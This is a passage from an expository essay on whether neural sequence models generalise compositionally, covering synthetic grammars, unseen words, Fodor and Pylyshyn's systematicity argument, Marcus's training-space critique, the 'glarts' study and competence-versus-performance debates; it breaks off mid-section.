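# Compositional generalisation on synthetic grammars: what tests with unseen vocabulary reveal about neural sequence models

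## Synthetic grammars, recursion and words a model has never seen

Compositional generalisation is the ability to handle new combinations of known parts by applying known rules. Anyone who understands "John loves Mary" also understands "Mary loves John", and in 1988 the philosophers Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn used this observation to argue against neural networks. Researchers still test whether neural sequence models, which read a string of symbols and predict the next one or write out another string, can generalise in this way. Most current ones are transformers, the design behind today's large language models. A common method is to invent a small language, show the model some of it, and test it on the rest. The meaning of a failure depends on exactly what was new in the test, how much evidence the model had about it, and what the model had to do with it.

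### A small invented language

Experimenters usually define synthetic languages with context-free grammars. In the standard definition, given in *Context-Free Recognition with Transformers* (2026), a grammar has a finite set of nonterminals (category symbols, such as N for noun), a finite alphabet of terminals (the words), a finite set of rules, and a start symbol S. A rule A → α allows the category A to be replaced by the sequence α regardless of the symbols around it, which is why the grammar is called "context-free". A derivation starts from S and applies rules until only words remain, and the language is the set of all strings that can be derived this way.

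Take a language with two nouns, two verbs and three rules for building a clause:

```
S → N V        N → dax, wug
S → N S V      V → fep, zup
S → S S
```

Here are two derivations in it. Each ends in a string of four words:

```
S ⇒ S S   ⇒ N V S   ⇒ N V N V ⇒ dax zup wug fep
S ⇒ N S V ⇒ N N V V           ⇒ dax wug fep zup
```

The strings "dax zup wug fep" and "dax wug fep zup" contain the same words, and in both "dax" belongs with "zup" and "wug" with "fep". In the first string, the two clauses are side by side. In the second, one clause comes between the noun and verb of the other, as in the English "the dog the cat chased ran". Linguists call this centre embedding.

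Both S → N S V and S → S S are recursive: they put an S inside an S, so they can apply again to their own output. Only S → N S V adds nesting depth, though. Depth here means the number of clauses that lie inside one another, and the S that merely joins two clauses has no noun or verb of its own and does not count as a level. So "dax zup wug fep" has depth 1 and "dax wug fep zup" has depth 2. (Conventions differ by one. Kim and Linzen (2020), in *COGS*, a test that turns English sentences into logical formulas, count a phrase without nesting as depth 0.)

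You can quickly check a string in this language by reading from left to right, adding one for each noun and subtracting one for each verb. The string is grammatical if the count never drops below zero and ends at zero, and its depth is the highest value the count reaches. Nouns behave like opening brackets and verbs like closing ones. *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) notes that languages of balanced brackets, called Dyck languages, are the usual formal stand-in for centre embedding. A model could therefore accept and reject every string correctly by counting, without tracking which noun goes with which verb. To test the pairing, an experimenter has to add something like agreement (say, "dax" takes only "zup", and "wug" only "fep") or require an output that spells out the pairs.

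A recursive grammar sets no limit on how deeply its sentences can nest. *An expressivity analysis of hierarchical modelling in deep transformers via bounded-depth grammars* (2026) excludes recursive grammars from its proofs, on the ground that limits on working memory keep deep nesting rare in human language. The difference matters a good deal for the tests, because no finite set of training data can distinguish a recursive grammar from one with a maximum depth. Strings of depth 1 and 2 fit both the rules above and a grammar that stops at depth 2. A learner trained on those strings can generalise to depth 3 only by making an assumption that the data don't supply.

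### What can be new

A test can give a model trained on many strings of depth 1 and 2 three kinds of new input. The first is a new word in a known position, such as "blick" in the noun slot of the simple clause "blick fep". The second is a known word in a new position. If "wug" appeared only in inner clauses during training, then "wug dax fep zup" puts it in the outer clause for the first time, although the sentence pattern is familiar. The third is a new structure, such as "dax wug dax fep zup fep", which has depth 3.

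Kim and Linzen distinguish lexical generalisation, which covers the cases that concern words, from structural generalisation, where the structure of the sentence never occurred in training. The distinction has become standard. *Structural generalization is hard for sequence-to-sequence models* (2022) argues that lexical generalisation "amounts to smart template filling" and that only structural generalisation thoroughly tests recursion. That seems right about recursion, but it slightly undersells the lexical cases, since a model that fails to put a new noun into an old template lacks a usable category of nouns.

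A single test can also confuse difficulty with new words and difficulty with new combinations. *Generalization without Systematicity* (2018), which introduced the SCAN commands, starts from the idea that a person who learns the verb "dax" immediately understands "dax twice". A model that fails at this may be unable to compose, or may just be slow to learn a new word. In *Rearranging the Familiar*, Loula, Baroni and Lake (2018) removed the second possibility by using only words on which their recurrent networks (an older design than the transformer) had trained heavily. The networks managed "jump around right" after many examples of other verbs with "around right", but they could not work out "around right" from "around" and "right". Unfamiliar vocabulary therefore does not fully explain these networks' failures.

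*Towards a Comparative Framework for Compositional AI Models* (Duneau, 2025) uses an older distinction between systematicity, the ability to handle exchanges of parts of the same grammatical type, and productivity, the ability to handle longer derivations from the same rules. Systematicity has degrees, following a scheme that Robert Hadley proposed in 1994. A weakly systematic learner can use a noun as a subject if it has met that noun as a subject before, while a strongly systematic learner can use it wherever the grammar allows a noun.

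Testing a model on deeper recursion, unlike testing it on new words, can also mean testing it on longer strings. A string of depth 3 needs at least six words, so if the training strings had at most four, a failure could come from length alone. Adding flat six-word strings such as "dax zup wug fep dax fep" to the training data rules out that explanation.

### How unseen is an unseen word?

"The model had never seen the word" can describe quite different situations.

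At one extreme, the model has no evidence about a new word. Suppose the model is asked whether "dax blick" is a sentence when "blick" appears nowhere in training. The string is a sentence if "blick" is a verb but not if it is a noun, and nothing in training indicates which it is. A human learner would have to guess too, so a score on such items reflects how the model guesses and doesn't show whether it has learned the rules. There are a few exceptions, such as "dax blick wug", which has an odd number of words and is therefore not a sentence whatever "blick" is. If the experimenter implies that "dax blick" is a sentence, for instance by asking for a translation, the model can infer that "blick" is a verb, but that evidence comes from the test item itself. The model still cannot know how to translate "blick" unless the output code simply copies words across.

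One exposure example can settle the category of a new word. If "blick zup" appears in training, "blick" must be a noun, because every sentence in the language begins with one. Any other grammatical sentence would also work, provided "blick" is its only unknown word and occurs in it once, because each sentence has equal numbers of nouns and verbs and the category can be found by counting the rest. In English, one example is often nearly as informative. Kim and Smolensky point out in *Testing for Grammatical Category Abstraction in Neural Language Models* that a speaker who hears "I saw a blick" can go on to say "the blick jumped". COGS gives its models a single exposure example for each case that needs one, and it is debatable whether that is too few. Kim and Linzen cite evidence that people can learn a word's meaning from one encounter, but also a study in which children just under three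 first heard eight distinct uses of an invented verb in the active before producing it in the passive.

Tests give a model the most help when they define the invented word in the prompt. *Evaluating Morphological Compositional Generalization in Large Language Models* (2024) borrowed from Jean Berko's 1958 "wug" test, which used invented words to probe what children know about word endings. The paper replaced real word roots with invented ones and gave the original root as the meaning. In a formal language, a written rule such as N → blick serves the same purpose. Informative context gives more help than a bare example but less than a definition, and results with it are uneven. In *Linguistic Productivity in Large Language Models* (2026), models inferred the meaning of an invented noun from the preceding text, but they did not apply to invented adjectives the restriction that makes "the asleep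 child" sound wrong.

Geiger, Karttunen and colleagues (2019), in *Posing Fair Generalization Tasks for Natural Language Inference*, define when a training set is fair. They use a deliberately simple learner that receives the tree structure of each example with the correct value at every node and memorises, for each operation in the tree, which inputs gave which output. A training set is fair if this learner then gets a perfect score, which it will if the training set includes every input that each operation could receive. Their toy case has eight sentences of propositional logic, built from true and false with "if–then", negation and an operator that changes nothing. Four well-chosen sentences are enough for training because together they cover all four pairs of truth values for "if–then" and both values for each of the other two operators. The remaining four sentences therefore make a fair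 test. Without such a guarantee, Geiger and colleagues argue, a failure could be due to the model or to data from which no model could have learned the task.

In the dax language, the lowest operation maps a word to its category. If "blick" never occurs in training, the simple learner's table has no entry for it, and the test is unfair. Once "blick zup" has occurred, the entry exists, and every higher rule deals only with N. The definition is harder to apply to new depths because it assumes a tree of fixed shape. A deeper sentence has nodes about which the simple learner has memorised nothing, unless the learner also assumes that a rule works the same way at every level. People who think a depth test is fair are accepting that assumption, usually without stating it.

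### Tokens, training and prompts

Language models process text as tokens, units from a fixed vocabulary that may be whole words or fragments. GPT-3, for example, splits "linguistics" into "ling", "u" and "istics" (Millière, 2024, *Language Models as Models of Language*). For each token the model has an embedding, a list of numbers that serves as its input whenever the token appears. The model scores each token as a possible output with another list, the unembedding, which in some models is the same as the embedding. During training, the model predicts the next token throughout a huge quantity of text, and the training algorithm compares each prediction with the actual token and adjusts the model's internal numbers, its weights, to reduce the error. Embeddings are learned in the same way.

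A model that was never trained on the invented word "blick" will probably still receive it as a couple of familiar fragments with well-trained embeddings. To present a token the model has never processed, an experimenter has to use a vocabulary entry that training left unchanged. Kim and Smolensky did this in 2021 with BERT, a transformer that fills in blanks. BERT's vocabulary has spare entries whose embeddings keep their random starting values throughout its original training. Kim and Smolensky assigned two of these entries to a new noun and a new verb, and trained only those two embeddings, on one sentence each. They then checked which of the two words BERT rated more probable in blanks that called for a noun or a verb. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) mentions more recent research on "neologism learning", which teaches models new meanings in a similar way, by adding one embedding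 and leaving the other parameters unchanged.

Prompting is the other way to give a model information. The text goes into the input and the weights do not change, so whatever the model learns from the text (in-context learning) is lost when the text is removed. The choice between training and prompting affects what an experimenter can claim. An experimenter who trains a small model from scratch knows all of its training data, but one who prompts a large pretrained model, or trains it further, does not. A word withheld from the experiment may have appeared thousands of times in the pretraining text. For example, a benchmark may treat "hedgehog" as new to the object position, although a model pretrained on much of the web has already encountered it there.

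The main reason to invent a grammar is to control what a model has seen. Millière compares the practice to studies that control what an animal encounters as it grows up. Kim and Linzen generated their sentences by rule to have full control over what the models saw, and to include constructions too rare to count on in natural text. Petty, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RELIC*, also generated the grammars at random, with up to 500 rules for building phrases and with words like "t59". So many pairs of grammar and string are possible that the chance of a model having seen a given one in training is negligible. With a formal language, experimenters can also set length, depth and number of rules separately, which is rarely possible in English. The drawback is that such strings have no meaning, which people constantly rely on when reading English.

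### Tasks and scores

In a judging task, the model reads a string and answers whether it belongs to the language. Petty and colleagues put the whole grammar in the prompt and ask for a yes or a no. Raw accuracy can overstate how well a model judges strings. Only 32 of the 256 four-word strings over "dax", "wug", "fep" and "zup" are grammatical, so a model that always answers no would be right 87.5% of the time. Petty and colleagues therefore weight the grammatical and ungrammatical strings equally, so a model that always gives the same answer scores 50%.

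Generation tasks ask the model to produce or continue a string, and they test its grasp of the grammar best at positions where some words are ruled out. After "dax wug fep", any of the four words can legally come next, so the model can only go wrong by stopping. After "dax wug fep zup", a verb would be wrong. *Understanding LLM Failures* describes the same problem with open-ended completion in English, where many verbs could finish a sentence. It recommends comparing the probabilities that a model gives to a matching and a mismatching form, such as "was" and "were".

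In translation tasks, the model has to rewrite the string in another code. In COGS, for example, "A cat smiled" becomes cat(x₁) AND smile.agent(x₂, x₁), where the numbers give the positions of the words, counting from zero. In a similar code, "dax zup wug fep" might become ZUP(DAX) FEP(WUG), and "dax wug fep zup" might become ZUP(DAX, FEP(WUG)). The model can no longer succeed just by counting nouns and verbs, because its output has to show which words belong together.

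Translation is usually scored by exact match, which counts an answer as correct only if every symbol is right. This is objective but harsh on long answers. A model that gets each symbol right 99% of the time, independently, will produce a flawless 20-symbol answer about 82% of the time. The longest correct answer in COGS has 480 symbols, and the same model would get it right less than once in a hundred tries. Because deeper sentences have longer translations, a collapse in exact match as depth grows could mean either that the model has no rule for nesting or that small errors accumulate over longer answers. Exact match alone is not enough to tell which.

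### What researchers disagree about

Suppose a model handles the dax language at depths 1 and 2 and fails at depth 3. It may never have learned the recursive rule, only patterns that happened to cover the training data. *Evaluating the Formal Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models through Chomsky Hierarchy* (2026) similarly interprets falling accuracy on more complex formal languages as a fundamental limitation. Another explanation uses the linguists' distinction between competence, what a system's knowledge would allow it to do, and performance, what it manages under limits of memory, attention and task. The model may well have the rule but fail because the test was too hard or gave it less help than human subjects get. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) points out that the researchers who reported failures on nested agreement had tested transformers without example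 sentences in the prompt, and that with examples a large model outdid people on almost all the constructions. Others think the training is mainly at fault, and that a network will learn structure once its training tasks cannot be solved without it. Millière counts meta-learning, which trains a model on many small related tasks, among the more promising results in that direction. A single failing score is consistent with all three explanations. Choosing between them requires knowing how a transformer processes an unseen word, how much depth adds to difficulty when length is equal, and whether a model given the rules actually applies them.

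## The case that the failures show missing structure

According to the first explanation, a model that handles the dax language at depths 1 and 2 but fails at depth 3 never had the recursive rule. People have defended different versions of this view for almost forty years. The most cautious version is that nothing in a neural network guarantees structure. A more specific version is that certain networks cannot extend a rule beyond the region their training covered. The strongest is that language models will never have any linguistic structure. Evidence against the strongest version may not count against the most cautious one.

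### Learning a language and memorising a phrase book

In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, Fodor and Pylyshyn argued against connectionism, the programme of explaining the mind through networks of simple units joined by weighted connections. Someone who had memorised a phrase book might know "John loves the girl" but not "the girl loves John", because you can learn any part of a phrase book without learning the rest. Real speakers who understand one of these sentences always understand the other.

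Their explanation is that sentences have parts. Suppose that a noun phrase, a transitive verb and another noun phrase make a sentence, that "John" and "the girl" are noun phrases, and that "loves" is a transitive verb. A speaker who knows this rule can understand all four of the sentences it allows: "John loves the girl", "the girl loves John", "John loves John" and "the girl loves the girl". Fodor and Pylyshyn argue that thought works the same way, since nobody can think that John loves the girl without being able to think that the girl loves John, and they conclude that mental representations must have parts too.

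The networks they had in mind had no such structure. One unit might stand for "a loves b" and another for "b loves a", but the labels are only for the reader's convenience, and a network with one of these units need not have the other. Similarly, a network could infer P from "P and Q and R" but not from "P and Q", or could do so only for an arbitrary set of premises. On this account, such gaps should be normal, and their absence needs explaining.

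Fodor and Pylyshyn accept that a network can be systematic, since anyone can adopt a policy of building networks that have the second unit whenever they have the first. They object that such a policy does not explain systematicity. They argue that a theory of the mind has to specify a mechanism that enforces it, and the only one they knew of was classical architecture, their term for symbols with internal structure and operations that respond to that structure.

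McLaughlin, in *Systematicity redux*, puts the challenge as a dilemma. If connectionism cannot explain why thought is systematic, it fails as a theory of cognitive architecture. If it explains this by building a language of thought out of units and connections, it offers no alternative to one. Connectionists quickly took up the challenge, but according to *On being systematically connectionist* (1994), it was generally unclear whether their models met it.

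The second half of the dilemma matters more in the debate about human minds than in testing language models. If a trained transformer implements the rules of the dax language, it has the structure, whether or not that counts as a success for connectionism.

Fodor and Pylyshyn say that systematicity is a property of syntax, not vocabulary. Learning words is like learning a phrase book, and you can know "cat" without knowing "deciduous conifer". So a model isn't unsystematic just because it hasn't learned what an invented word like "blick" means. It is unsystematic if it has learned that "blick" is a noun but can use it only as a subject. They cite evidence from Steven Pinker that children never go through a stage of treating noun phrases differently in subject and object positions.

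Connectionists had doubted that recursion is essential to human thought, because people can hardly process sentences like "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved". Fodor and Pylyshyn replied that centre embedding makes heavy demands on memory, and that people have no trouble with other recursive sentences, such as the nursery rhyme about the house that Jack built. That seems a good reply, but anyone who accepts it for people can't treat a network's failure on deep centre embedding as sufficient evidence that the network lacks the recursive rule.

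### Extending a rule to any item

The psychologist Gary Marcus made the complaint testable. A rule with a variable, such as "whatever x is, the answer is x", covers items the learner has never seen. In *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism*, Marcus (1998) argued that the most popular networks of the time could not learn such rules from examples.

His argument depends on the idea of a training space. Each input is a row of features that are either on or off, and the training space contains every input in which each feature has a value it took in training. If a network is trained on 101 and 011, the input 111 is inside the space because each digit was 1 in at least one training input. The input 110 is outside it because the last digit was never 0.

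Marcus trained networks to copy ten-digit binary numbers. When he trained them on all 1,024 numbers, they learned the task. When he trained a network only on the even numbers, which end in 0, and then gave it ten ones, it produced nine ones and a zero. Changing the learning rate, the number of hidden units or the number of layers made no difference. In informal tests with five-digit numbers, adults who had seen only even examples consistently copied the final 1. Marcus notes that the network's output isn't wrong, because the last digit had been 0 in every example. The examples fit both copying every digit, as the adults did, and copying all but the last digit and ending with 0, as the network did.

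The reason lies in how these networks learn. The standard training algorithm, back-propagation, changes the weight of the connection from unit *a* to output unit *j* by

```
change = η × (t_j − o_j) × o_j × (1 − o_j) × x_a
```

Here x_a is the activity of unit *a*, o_j is the output that unit *j* gave, t_j is the output it should have given, and η sets the step size. If input unit *a* is inactive throughout training, x_a is always zero and the unit's connections keep their random starting weights. The formula also has no term for any other output unit, so training the network to copy nine digits does not train the output unit for the tenth.

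Marcus found the same limit with words. He trained a simple recurrent network on sentences such as "a rose is a rose" and "a tulip is a tulip". This kind of network reads one word at a time and carries some memory forward. People tend to complete "a blicket is a" with "blicket", but the network did not. It had a separate unit for each word, so Marcus argued that training it on 999 words would not help it with the thousandth.

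Networks sometimes did handle a new word correctly, but Marcus thought they did so for the wrong reason. He trained one on sentences in which John and Bill each love Mary and Susan. It then completed "John blickets" with "Mary" or "Susan" about equally strongly, as a person might. But after further training on "John blickets Susan" alone, its prediction of "Mary" weakened, whereas a person would find "John blickets Mary" no less grammatical than before. This example is weaker than the others because the network's task was to predict the next word, and lowering the odds of "Mary" is a sensible response to repeated training on "Susan". The change doesn't show that "John blickets Mary" has become ungrammatical for the network.

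Marcus thought that some networks could avoid this limit. A network with a separate bank of units for each variable, and a way to copy the contents of one bank into another, could extend a rule to anything the units can represent. *Systematicity* reports simulations consistent with this. Two widely used kinds of network generalised by structure less than human subjects did, while tensor networks, which support relations between items, overcame the limit. A later proof establishes a related limit for fully connected networks, though transformers can also move information from one position in a text to another.

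Marcus's argument also depends on how words are coded. He gave every word its own unit, so a new word necessarily lay outside the training space. A large language model usually receives an invented word as familiar fragments, and by his definition such a word may well lie inside that space. He left open how well networks generalise there, so his argument does not predict that a language model will fail on an invented word made of familiar fragments.

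### Infants and new syllables

Marcus's argument needs evidence that people extend rules to new items, preferably people too young to have been taught any rules. In 1999 he and three colleagues published an experiment with seven-month-old infants. Each infant spent about two minutes hearing three-syllable strings that followed one pattern, either ABA, as in "ga ti ga", or ABB, as in "ga ti ti". The test strings used only new syllables, as in "wo fe wo" and "wo fe fe". The infants looked longer towards the source of the sound when the test strings followed the unfamiliar pattern.

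None of the test syllables had occurred before, so the infants could not have used statistics about which syllable tends to follow which to tell the two patterns apart. One version compared AAB with ABB. Both contain an immediate repetition, so the infants could not have succeeded just by noticing a repetition. Marcus concluded that infants can learn rules over variables, and that a simple recurrent network with one unit per syllable could not.

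Connectionists accepted that the infants had generalised but disputed that they had used rules. A seven-month-old has already heard a great deal of speech, and may have learned from it to notice when two sounds are the same. Statistical learning based on sameness rather than particular syllables could then produce the result. Mark Seidenberg and Jeffrey Elman first trained a network to classify whether each syllable matched the one before, and it went on to distinguish the infants' patterns in new syllables. Marcus objected that the training signal had supplied the rule from outside, since labelling syllables "same" or "different" already required comparing arbitrary syllables.

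He had also tested whether background experience helps. He taught a network to copy all ten digits, which gave it practice with every unit, and then taught it to reverse strings using only even numbers. It still failed to reverse the odd ones. This is good evidence that general familiarity with the items isn't enough. More relevant experience might be enough, and nobody knows exactly what experience the infants had. The infant experiment is strong evidence that people generalise early and to items they have never heard, but much weaker evidence about the mechanism they use.

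### A sentence about glarts

The best-known recent failures with an invented word come from *Fundamental Principles of Linguistic Structure Are Not Represented by ChatGPT* (2025), by Murphy, Leivada and colleagues, including Marcus. They gave 26 prompts to o3-mini-high, a small OpenAI reasoning model at its highest effort setting. Reasoning models work through intermediate steps before they answer. A first version, *Fundamental Principles of Linguistic Structure are Not Represented by o3*, was posted in February 2025, and a journal published the paper that December.

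The model gave a reasonable answer when asked whether "Dogs dogs dog dog dogs" is grammatical. It was then told to pretend that "glart" refers to a group of alien creatures and also to the action of pleasing, and asked about "Glarts glarts glart glart glarts glarts". It said this was grammatical, and said the same when two more "glarts" were added to the end. According to the paper, the correct answer is no in both cases.

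The five-word version without the extra word is grammatical, and it goes like this:

```
Glarts   glarts   glart    glart    glarts
noun     noun     verb     verb     noun
```

The sentence means "Aliens that aliens please please aliens". The second and third words form a relative clause with "that" left out, as in "people dogs like". The fourth word is the main verb and the fifth is its object. The verbs agree with their subjects because plural nouns take the verb form "glart", not "glarts".

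The six-word string cannot be parsed as a main clause with relative clauses of this type. A main clause needs a subject, a verb and an object, which makes three words. Each relative clause adds two more, a noun and a verb, because its object is the noun it describes. The total is therefore always odd, which rules out strings of six or eight words. A seventh word would have made the string grammatical, since "Glarts glarts glart glart glarts glarts glart" means "Aliens that aliens please please aliens that aliens please".

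One way around the count is to leave out the main verb's object, as in "they aim to please", which makes the total even. The main verb then has to come last. The last word is "glarts", which as a verb needs a singular subject, but the subject is the plural "glarts" at the start.

The remaining possibility is a compound noun. English has "sports fans" and "arms dealers", so "glarts glarts" could just about mean aliens who have something to do with aliens. The string would then mean that aliens whom aliens please please alien-aliens. This reading is strained, because English normally puts the first noun of a compound in the singular ("dog lovers"), and it would equally allow any number of further "glarts". Most linguists would probably still reject the string, but its ungrammaticality is a little less certain than the paper suggests. Murphy and colleagues do not discuss this reading. They report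 that, in explaining the six-word string, the model confused the role of the middle words and misinterpreted the final ones, and that its tree for the eight-word string did not match the words it had been given. If so, the model did not base its "yes" on a sound parse.

It is harder to tell whether the invented word caused the failure, because the "dogs" string was grammatical and the "glarts" strings were not, so the word and the right answer changed together. A model inclined to say yes to strings of this sort would produce the same results, and three of the paper's authors had reported a bias towards yes in earlier language models. However, o3-mini-high was if anything too strict on another prompt, where it rejected all eleven ungrammatical sentences but also three of the five grammatical ones. Testing a five-word "glart" string and a six-word "dog" string would have settled the matter,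 but the paper does not report results for either.

Murphy and colleagues also tested centre embedding by asking the model whether "The doctor the nurse the hospital had hired met John" is acceptable. The sentence opens with three noun phrases but has only two verbs, so one is missing. "The doctor the nurse the hospital had hired met liked John" would be complete. The model accepted the incomplete sentence, and when asked for a tree, it added an extra "met". This is better evidence about nesting than the "glart" strings, because the whole task is to keep track of open clauses. But Fodor and Pylyshyn conceded that people find sentences of this shape hard, and the paper has no human scores.

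The paper describes the study as preliminary and the sample as small, and notes that the bad trees may reflect trouble with drawing rather than with syntax. After the original tests in the chat interface, the researchers ran every prompt three more times through OpenAI's API, and accuracy was close to the original results. The repeat runs make it unlikely that the errors were flukes, but they can't show that the errors would recur with other sentences of the same type, because each run used the same wording.

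Murphy and colleagues conclude that deep learning has reached a limit in compositionality that more computing power alone will not overcome, and that o3 handles "horizontal" relations between words far better than "vertical" hierarchical ones. A handful of items tested on one small model from early 2025 is too little evidence for such broad conclusions. Other linguists working at about the same time used more sentences and reached a more favourable verdict. Pohl, reporting for the University of California, describes how Gašper Beguš and his team asked several versions of ChatGPT and Meta's Llama 3.1 to analyse and diagram 120 complex sentences. Beguš concluded that the most advanced models can reflect on how language is organised. Murphy and colleagues reply that o3-mini-high, which is newer than the o1 model at the centre of that work, failed at something more elementary.

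### Are language models the wrong kind of thing?

The boldest version of the view does not depend on test scores. In *Large language models are not about natural language*, Bolhuis, Moro and colleagues (2025) describe language models as probabilistic systems that analyse "flattened" strings of words. In their account, human language is a system in the mind that recursively builds the hierarchical structures that determine meaning. A child builds these structures with little input, while a model needs vast amounts of text. They argue that a language model may imitate human language, but can never be a human language system in its current probabilistic form.

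The differences in learning are real, and nobody in this debate disputes the gap in data. But the argument infers what a trained model can contain from what goes into it and how training adjusts it. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe a closely related mistake, the redescription fallacy, which is to infer that a system trained to predict tokens does nothing else. A flat string can be evidence of a hierarchy, and predicting the string well may require recovering that hierarchy. They cite models trained only on text in which subject and verb were adjacent, which still made verbs agree with their subjects when many words separated them. A model that had learned only to match the verb to the preceding word would have failed.

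Millière and Buckner take a subtler sceptical view more seriously. On this view, models do produce new sentences, but they interpolate, doing well on cases close enough to their training data and poorly elsewhere. This is essentially Marcus's training space with a vaguer boundary. The view is easier to defend than the claim that models have no structure, but harder to test, because researchers must specify in advance what counts as close.

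### The reply from productivity

Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, argue that neural networks now also produce the behaviour once taken as evidence for symbols in the human mind. Language models can combine ideas that are unlikely to have appeared together in training, for example by writing a proof in the style of Shakespeare that there are infinitely many primes. In one study, about 67% of the sentences that GPT-2, a 2019 model, generated had a syntactic structure that appeared nowhere in its training data. Most of its new text was also syntactically correct, so the novelty did not come only from mistakes.

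That is strong evidence against the phrase-book picture, but weaker evidence of recursion than it looks. Long sentences have so many possible structures that a new one is easy to produce by combining familiar phrases in a new order, without nesting anything more deeply than the training text did. On unbounded productivity, Griffiths and colleagues point out that people also fail on deep centre embedding, and that certain training methods and position encodings substantially improve how networks handle longer inputs.

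Griffiths and colleagues also concede that new architectures alone did not solve Fodor and Pylyshyn's problem, since networks trained on perfectly systematic data still do not reliably generalise systematically. Changes in capitalisation or spelling can alter a language model's behaviour in ways that look unsystematic. The networks that act most as if they used symbols were trained on data that symbolic systems produced, including computer code. Griffiths and colleagues conclude that symbols describe the problem a mind has to solve, while something closer to a neural network may describe how the mind solves it.

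Most of this evidence is consistent with Fodor and Pylyshyn's cautious claim that nothing in a network guarantees systematicity. A network that becomes systematic after enough of the right training doesn't contradict it. Their further claim, that gaps should be everywhere, is less well supported. Today's language models do have gaps, but not the kind where a model handles "John loves the girl" and fails on "the girl loves John".

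### What would count against it

The view can be tested. If nothing pushes a network towards structure, then networks with the same design and training data but different random starting weights should often end up with different gaps. A design that reliably produced the same rule-like generalisation from data that fit other rules equally well would have something like the enforcing mechanism Fodor and Pylyshyn thought was missing. Marcus's argument implies that a network will fail on any item outside the training space, however many examples of the rule it has had. If even one network without built-in variables regularly copied such items, it would be a counterexample, at least for its architecture.

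Fodor and Pylyshyn defend human competence by noting that people often do better with more time or with pencil and paper. They take this as a sign that people had the knowledge but were short of resources. By the same standard, a model that fails at depth 3 when it must answer at once but succeeds when it can write out its steps probably had the rule, or enough of it to work with. A model that had only patterns for depths 1 and 2 should gain little from writing out its steps.

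A better test of the wall that Murphy and colleagues describe than their own prompts could use many invented words and equal numbers of grammatical and ungrammatical strings, with real-word versions of each. If there is a wall, larger models of the same general design should keep failing. If they succeed, a defender of Fodor and Pylyshyn's theory of the mind could still preserve it by saying that those models have come to implement symbols, but would then be granting that the models have the structure.

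## The case that the failures show a difficult or unequal test

Most English speakers give up on "The rat the cat the dog chased killed ate the malt". It means that the dog chased the cat, the cat killed the rat, and the rat ate the malt. Noam Chomsky and George Miller, who discussed the sentence in 1963, thought it confusing but grammatical, and most linguists agree. They don't conclude from people's difficulty that English speakers lack a rule for relative clauses. People who attribute the models' failures to a difficult or unequal test argue that we likewise shouldn't conclude that the models lack the rules being tested.

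### Why people keep the credit

Chomsky's distinction between competence and performance allows for this. Fodor and Pylyshyn had already attributed the difficulty of centre embedding to memory, and Hardt's *Sparks of Pure Competence in LLMs* (2025) explains how it arises. A centre-embedded clause interrupts the outer clause before it is finished. By the time readers reach "the dog", three nouns still lack verbs. The psycholinguist Edward Gibson attributes the breakdown in comprehension to the load these unfinished clauses place on memory. Short-term memory for non-linguistic material also gets worse as interfering items accumulate, so there is evidence for the memory limit beyond the sentences it is meant to explain.

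Crediting speakers with an unlimited rule for centre embedding is still partly a theoretical choice. Hardt cites a survey of seven European languages that found almost no triple centre embedding in ordinary writing and almost no double centre embedding in speech. A rule with a built-in maximum of two or three levels would fit that behaviour too. Linguists prefer the unlimited rule because it is simpler and because memory limits can explain why deep embedding is rare.

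People also have trouble with the kind of missing verb that o3-mini-high overlooked in Murphy and colleagues' sentence about the doctor, the nurse and the hospital. In 1999 Gibson and James Thomas gave people almost the same sentence, "The patient who the nurse who the clinic had hired met Jack". Their subjects rated such sentences as no less acceptable than the complete versions. When Morten Christiansen presented similar sentences in a way that prevented rereading, people preferred the ones with the missing verb. If the model's answer proved that it lacks hierarchical structure, the same would have to be said of Gibson and Thomas's subjects.

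### When a model deserves the same allowance

Chaz Firestone argued in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020) that comparisons of people and machines should distinguish performance from competence. But limited memory, which can excuse human errors, does not automatically excuse a model's. A transformer has access to every word in its input, while a person has to remember them. Shalom Lappin, in *LLM and Human Modes of Representation*, cites this access to context as the reason models now surpass people on most linguistic tasks. If a model fails on a nested sentence of a dozen words, forgetting the first noun is an unlikely cause, so anyone defending the model's competence has to identify some other limit.

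Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, give two conditions for blaming a demand of the test. The demand must actually lower performance, and it must be independent of the ability that the test is supposed to measure. Their example is a comparison by Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank. One way to test agreement is to show a model "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied" and ask which is better English. Another is to check which sentence the model finds more probable. The second method often gives better results. Answering a question about grammar is a separate skill from tracking agreement, so both conditions hold. (The "glart" test also relied on explicit judgements.)

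Hu and Roger Levy go further in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023). They suggest identifying a model's competence with the probabilities it assigns to strings, and its performance with how it responds to prompts. This is a useful rule of thumb, but the probabilities also depend on the preceding text, as the dispute over nested agreement later showed.

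Millière and Rathkopf point out that computation is another possible limit. A transformer does a fixed amount of computation before producing each token, and theoretical results show that it cannot solve many step-by-step problems if it has to answer immediately. Writing out intermediate steps lets it do more computation before it answers.

Millière and Rathkopf also describe networks that have a general method and fail anyway. Researchers trained small transformers on modular addition, which is addition on a clock face. The networks formed a circuit that solved the task in general, but memorised answers kept interfering with it until later in training. This is a very clear case of competence without performance. Researchers had to examine the networks' internals to find it, because the test scores alone would have looked like failure.

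The condition of independence is hard to apply to nesting. Producing an answer in the right format clearly has nothing to do with recursion. It is less clear whether keeping track of which nouns still need verbs is separate from recursion, because that is most of what processing a nested sentence involves. Fodor and Pylyshyn's point about pencil and paper suggests relieving the demand of keeping track, without supplying a rule, to see whether the failure goes away.

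### Forty practice trials against none

The best-known attempt to do this concerns subject-verb agreement. In *Can Transformers Process Recursive Nested Constructions, Like Humans?*, Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues (2022) tested the GPT-2 models and RoBERTa, transformers from 2019, on openings such as "The keys that the man holds". They compared the probabilities the models gave to the singular and plural verb forms. The GPT-2 models made almost no errors on the inner verb ("holds"). When the researchers added three words, as in "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds", performance fell below chance in one condition.

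In the PSP condition, the three nouns are plural, singular and plural, as in "The actors that the boy behind the daughters", where the next verb has to be singular to agree with "boy". GPT-2 usually gave the plural verb a higher probability. RoBERTa did too, and it also scored below chance on the reverse pattern (singular, plural, singular). Lakretz and colleagues concluded that syntactic processing is brittle in transformers compared with humans.

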